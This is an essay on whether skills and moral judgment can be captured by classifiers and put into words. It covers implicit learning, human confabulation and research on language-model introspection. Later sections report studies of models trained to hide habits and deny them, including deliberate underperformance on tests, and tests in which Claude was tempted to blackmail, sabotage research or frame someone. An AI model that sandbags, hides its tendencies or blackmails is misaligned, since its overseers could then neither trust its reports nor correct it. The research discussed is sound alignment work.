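Imagine a classifier that passes all these tests. It reads a description of an action in non-moral terms and says whether the action is cruel, and it agrees with thoughtful people on new cases of every kind anyone can think of. Write $d$ for the description, $w$ for the classifier's weights and $f$ for the calculation it performs. It calls an action cruel when

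$$f(d, w) > 0$$

The list of weights is finite, and the calculation uses only multiplication, addition and similar steps. The condition on the left therefore specifies, in finite and wholly non-moral terms, which actions the classifier classifies as cruel.

By itself this would be trivial, since a long enough table could do the same for any finite set of descriptions. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{200}$ strings of 50 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones would still vastly outnumber the weights of any model. A classifier that got new descriptions right could not be storing them separately. It would have found something much shorter than a list that captures the verdicts people give, at least over the range of cases tested, and no such thing can exist if strong shapelessness is true.

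Modest shapelessness would be compatible with the classifier, because the weights are not among the descriptive concepts we have, and nobody could use billions of them to decide how to treat a friend. McDowell could accept the classifier and keep most of his view, since he claims only that there need be no pattern at the descriptive level and that virtuous people don't reach verdicts by deducing them from one.

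He could also reasonably object that the test leaves out the hardest part. On McDowell's account, much of moral skill is seeing which fact about a situation matters most. Someone at a party may fail to notice that a friend is upset, or may notice but not see that this matters more than the party. Whoever wrote "her friend was in trouble" in a test case had already picked that fact from thousands, and so had done some of what moral skill requires. A fairer test would give the classifier hours of unedited video.

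Even perfect agreement with people's judgments would not show that a classifier's verdicts were right. Suppose engineers trained a classifier on the moral judgments of a slaveholding society, and it matched that society's views on every new case. By the usual measure it would be excellent, yet it would label returning an escaped slave as honest and helping one as theft. Tracking the society's judgments more accurately would make it more reliably wrong, and testing it on further judgments from the same society would never reveal the mistake.

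McNaughton and Rawling similarly separate the two issues, arguing that even if reasons for acting fall into a descriptive pattern, the fact that something is a reason is not itself a descriptive fact. A critic of slavery who disagreed with the classifier would have to argue about what slavery does to people, and citing the classifier's score would not answer that argument.

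## Putting a tacit ability into words

People who disagree with a moral verdict usually ask for the reasons behind it, and someone who has only learned to sort cases may have none to give. Articulation means stating in words the rule or cues by which one classifies. Chick sexers could do this only in part, since they knew where to look but had no rule that covered every bird. Someone may also confidently state a rule they don't use, and this failure is harder to notice. Driving instructors try to do the reverse with their pupils, turning a stated rule into an ability, and AI companies now try to do the same with their models.

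### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorize strings of consonants without telling them that the strings obeyed a grammar, a set of rules about which letters could follow which. He then told them that there were rules and asked them which new strings obeyed them. They were right about 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but couldn't say what the rules were. Reber concluded that they had learned the grammar without being aware of it.

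Some participants don't realize that they have learned anything. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* cites a later experiment in which people sorted 65 percent of the strings correctly when they said they were literally guessing. However, the result comes from only ten people, whose scores varied widely, and some people may call an answer a guess when they have a weak hunch.

It is less clear that the participants had learned the grammar. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* gives the example of the string NVJTVJ, which contains the pairs NV, VJ, JT and TV. Someone who remembers which pairs occurred during training can reject a new string containing NT without knowing any rule about whole strings. This method works well in grammars like Reber's because the permitted pairs and triplets capture most of the structure. In 1990, Pierre Perruchet and Chantal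 Pacteau found that people who had studied only a list of letter pairs sorted new strings nearly as well as those who had studied whole strings. *Concurrent visual sequence learning* cites similar evidence that people may rely on fragments they know explicitly. They may not even need fragments, since *Cross-situational word learning is both implicit and strategic* mentions a model that sorts strings by their overall similarity to remembered ones, much as Nosofsky's model sorts mushrooms.

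If the participants sorted strings by letter pairs, they were right to say they didn't know the grammar, because they weren't using it. A fairer test is to ask what they did use. In 1984, Don Dulany and colleagues had people mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and the marked parts were enough to account for how well they sorted. In 1989, Robert Mathews and colleagues asked people to write instructions for an unseen partner. The partners did better than chance but clearly worse than the writers, so the writers could put some of their ability into words, though probably not all of it.

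### Reasons that people make up

Reber's participants admitted that they couldn't explain themselves, but people sometimes give explanations that are wrong. "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, collects cases of this. In one, they asked passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of people chose the one on the far right and only 12 percent the one on the far left. People gave reasons such as the knit or the feel of the fabric. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

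Another experiment suggests where such explanations come from. Students read a file on a job applicant and judged her on several qualities. Some versions of the file said, for example, that she was attractive or that she had spilled coffee during the interview, and the researchers compared the versions to measure how much each detail affected the judgments. The students' accounts of what had influenced them were mostly inaccurate, but closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file and were only asked how such details would affect someone. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices as an outsider would, from common beliefs about what influences choices.

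The stocking experiment can be interpreted differently. People probably examined the pairs from left to right, and the last pair may really have felt better to them. If so, "it felt softer" was a true report of why they chose that pair, but they missed what caused the feeling. People can also report what influences their choices much more accurately than Nisbett and Wilson's examples suggest. In a 2025 experiment by Adam Morris and colleagues, the importance that people said they gave to different features of the options correlated at about 0.80 with the importance those features had in their choices.

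### Models that describe what they have learned

A language model trained only on examples is in much the same position as Reber's participants, and researchers can ask it what it has learned. Early results were poor. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) used rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. For ten kinds of rule, it then classified more than 90 percent of new strings correctly, including strings altered to mislead it. But when they asked it to state the rule, it failed in all 200 cases. Training on correct explanations hardly helped. GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72 percent of the time, but it had the labeled examples in front of it and could have worked out the rule by reading them.

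Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, removed that possibility. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. No statement named the city, and the researchers showed the model none of them when they later asked which city it was. On average, the model gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56 percent of the time. Other models were trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs from an unnamed function, such as 19 and 6, and could often write the function down (divide by three and round down). They did poorly on more complicated functions. They also did poorly, though better than chance, when the examples came from a mixture of two functions and had no label like "City 50337" to link them.

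Models can also put their own learned habits into words. In "Tell Me About Yourself" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer gambles over safe payments, using examples that never described this preference. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code likewise described their code as insecure.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for something more exact. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who is buying a condo, and gave each one a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five features. The character always chooses the option $x$ with the higher score

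$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ measures how much of feature $i$ the option has and $w_i$ is the character's weight for it. Suppose Macbeth cares only about light, with a weight of 100, and ceiling height, with a weight of −50. A condo with 0.6 for light and 0.8 for height scores 60 − 40 = 20. One with 0.4 and 0.1 scores 40 − 5 = 35, so Macbeth chooses the darker condo with the low ceiling. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character and never showed it a weight. When they asked how heavily it was weighing each feature, its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that its own choices revealed. After they trained it to report the weights of half the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74, close to the best result for people.

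### Whether the report comes from the ability

A report of an ability can be accurate without drawing on that ability, and it can also be fluent but false. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic reported that when Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. It had actually combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit. Anthropic suggested that Claude learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but has to develop its own ways of doing arithmetic. This closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's diagnosis, since anyone would give the schoolbook method as their answer, whatever was happening inside them.

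Researchers first have to rule out general knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues did this by choosing the weights at random, so that no one could guess from common sense that Macbeth, for example, likes low ceilings. As a check, they asked GPT-4o the same questions before it had learned the characters' choices. Its answers correlated at only 0.10 with the weights the trained model used.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used a design very like that of the job-applicant experiment, but tested behaviors that people are more likely to want to know about than random weights. They measured how often models did things such as lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, then asked the models to predict how these rates would vary from one situation to another.

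| Who the question was about, and what the model saw | Average correlation with actual behavior |
|---|---|
| The model itself, with a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| AI agents in general, with the same description | 0.16 |
| The model itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |

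Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The main effect was that models predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for a generic agent. The twelve entries tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. More capable models were no better at identifying their own tendencies. For some kinds of behavior, the models differed so little from one another that self-knowledge could add almost nothing, but they differed a great deal in tests of following company policy while using tools.

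Random weights rule out general knowledge as the source of a report, but the report could still bypass the ability it describes. Suppose that training on gambles strengthens a mechanism that picks the gamble, and separately makes the model more likely to say "bold" when asked to describe itself. The report would be true, but it would stay the same if someone later removed the preference for gambles. Morris and Plunkett (2025) name this problem causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, and point out that Betley and colleagues had already recognized it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made a model describe itself as risk-seeking by adding only one fixed list of numbers to its activations. A different, nearly unrelated list did the same for insecure code, which suggests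 that these models had no general faculty for observing themselves.

One way around the problem is to change the inner state directly and see whether the report changes too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the activation pattern for a known concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Models sometimes named the concept correctly. Since the experimenter chose the concept, training could not have taught the model which answer to give. But according to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models may notice that something has been inserted but make up what it is.

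Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, come closest to testing whether an ability and a report share a mechanism, a question raised by Davies's account of tacit knowledge. They repeated the experiment with the characters on Qwen3-32B and examined the model during training. After 1,000 steps, the correlation between the model's choices and the intended weights was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. By step 3,000 the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model could choose well long before it could describe how it chose, and it was never trained to give such descriptions.

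The researchers then taught new characters to the early and late versions and estimated how much each small part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the late version, the parts that mattered most for both tasks were around layer 38. In the early version, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49, which comes too late for the reporting mechanism to use. When the researchers switched on only the parts most important for one task and tested the model on the other, the early version needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the late version to recover the same share of its behavior. The difference is clear on average, but individual models overlap. A model that reports accurately but shares few parts between the two tasks might be what Atkinson and colleagues call "a correct confabulator".

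Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, would require more than a causal link. They discuss a model that reads its own text and correctly infers that its randomness setting was high. The setting helped cause the report, but any other reader could have made the same inference. This objection matters for whether models introspect, but less for whether they can put an ability into words, since a tennis player who learns from a video how she serves can still describe her serve correctly.

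Researchers can also train models to put their habits into words. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of a model different known habits and trained one small set of extra weights to make all of them describe their habits. They then added these weights to 56 other models that had hidden habits and had been trained to deny them. Of these, 50 described their habit correctly at least some of the time. But the weights also produce false reports. Two models that deliberately underperformed on tests reported something of the kind in 33 percent of their answers, but models with other hidden habits did so in about 16 percent. Investigators would therefore do better to treat such reports as leads to check.

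### Leaving the rules behind

A learner driver may start with a rule such as "shift up at 20 miles an hour", while an experienced driver shifts by the sound of the engine and the slope of the road. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart Dreyfus, an engineer, based an account of skill on such cases in *Mind over Machine* (1986). On their account, novices follow rules about features anyone can recognize. With practice, they come to notice features no one has defined for them, then to choose plans, and finally to see at once what to do. The brothers think experts no longer use the rules at all. Hubert Dreyfus later said that believing the rules have merely become unconscious is like believing a cyclist's training wheels are still there but invisible.

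They cite Air Force instructors who taught trainee pilots a fixed order for looking at their instruments. Eye tracking showed that the instructors did not follow this order themselves. In another demonstration, Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, had to add up numbers read out at about one per second while playing very fast chess against a slightly weaker master. He still held his own, although the sums left him little attention for analyzing positions.

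Critics reply that experts think more than this suggests. In *Thought in Action* (2016), the philosopher Barbara Montero, a former ballet dancer, argues that experts often improve their performance by attending to what they are doing. In chess, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters make more serious blunders in rapid games than in slow ones, so the extra time for thought must help them. Kaplan's games show that a master can play good chess without much deliberation, but they don't show that deliberation adds nothing.

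The comparison with training wheels also leaves out the possibility that practice builds a rule into the expert's brain as a mechanism, so that the expert no longer consults the rule but still tracks it. The Air Force instructors evidently did not track the order they taught, but an accountant who no longer thinks about carrying may well track the rule for carrying. "Experts leave rules behind" could be true of one skill and false of another, and we can use Davies's conditions to check each one.

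### Training on examples or on principles

Stating a rule helps engineers because examples alone don't determine which rule is meant. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that several unrelated or even conflicting reasons could explain why someone prefers one answer to another. A written principle can specify which reason counts. But the model still has to apply the principle, so the regress that made definitions fail arises again.

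Language models can turn descriptions into behavior. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. When the model played Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In late 2024, OpenAI described a more elaborate method, deliberative alignment. A model first receives requests together with the company's written safety policy and writes out reasoning that applies the policy. A second model grades the results and discards the bad ones. Engineers then remove the policy from the requests and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. A further round of training rewards answers that fit the policy. OpenAI reported that the training carried over to encoded requests and requests in other languages, even when it had used only plain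 English.

Anthropic puts more weight on judgment in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and values it wants its model Claude to have and which it uses in training. In a passage that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes, the constitution grants that clear rules are predictable and easy to check, but says they "fail to anticipate every situation". It says judgment can weigh competing considerations in new situations. The Dreyfus brothers would agree with this, but would doubt that a document could teach judgment.

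In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of teaching Claude. They tested versions of the model in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They measured training material in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Gave in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
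| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because the model never faces a temptation in that training. It only advises people who do, following the constitution. The model also did better on a broad test of misbehavior than models trained on examples that closely resembled the temptations. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail.

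Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating good behavior alone, and that doing both works best. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because the answers that gave reasons were still examples, and they may have been better in other ways too. When Claude wrote the advice, it revised each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent, so part of the difference may come from the quality of the examples. The tests also do not show whether the model resists temptation because of the reasons it gives. Claude explained addition fluently too, but its explanation did not match how it got the answer.

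*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) proposes training a model to reason about whatever principles it is given. Each training request includes a random selection from a large pool of principles, so the model can't succeed by memorizing one set, and the researchers test it on principles and subjects it has not seen. Such a model has an explicit criterion in the text it consults, and editing that text is an easy way to correct it. A model that has absorbed its principles in training can act on them without being given the text, but changing them requires retraining.

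### Whether it is fair to ask why it is a cat

Most people who recognize a cat can't say what makes it one, so it may seem unfair to demand an explanation from a machine. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that a complete explanation is impossible in both cases. Plato is said to have defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes to have refuted him with a plucked rooster. If language contains no exact rule for using a word like "cat", then a network that has learned to use the word can't supply one either. Demichelis adds that a useful explanation has to leave things out, just as a useful map has to be smaller than the country it shows. He therefore recommends accepting partial interpretations instead of seeking full transparency.

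Demichelis is right about definitions, but someone who asks "Why did you call it a cat?" may want to know which features the answer depended on, and rarely wants a definition. The question about features can have a useful partial answer. In "Why Should I Trust You?" (2016), Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They showed 27 students some of its answers, including a husky in snow that it had called a wolf, and ten trusted the classifier. The researchers then showed them which parts of each picture had most affected the answer. This revealed the classifier's reliance on snow without a definition of "wolf", and only three students still trusted it.

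People are often bad at answering this question about themselves, as the stocking experiment suggests, so a machine that can't answer it is no worse in that respect. But its engineers should still look for the answer, which they can do even if the network can't describe itself. We can usually trust a stranger who says "that's a cat" because, in our long experience, people rarely confuse cats with sofas or snow. A new classifier has no such record outside its tests, and its mistakes may be unlike ours. Engineers can also test it in ways that nobody could test a person, by changing one detail of a picture thousands of times or switching off parts of the network.

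"Why?" can also be a request for a justification. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know more than which numbers lowered her score. If it fell because of her postal code, she can reply that where she lives doesn't show whether she will repay. A bank that asks a loan officer for reasons expects an answer the applicant could dispute, even if the officer first judged by instinct. It is fair to expect the same from a bank that uses a machine, because the bank chose to act on the machine's answer. Calling an animal a cat usually needs no such defense, and pointing to the animal is enough.
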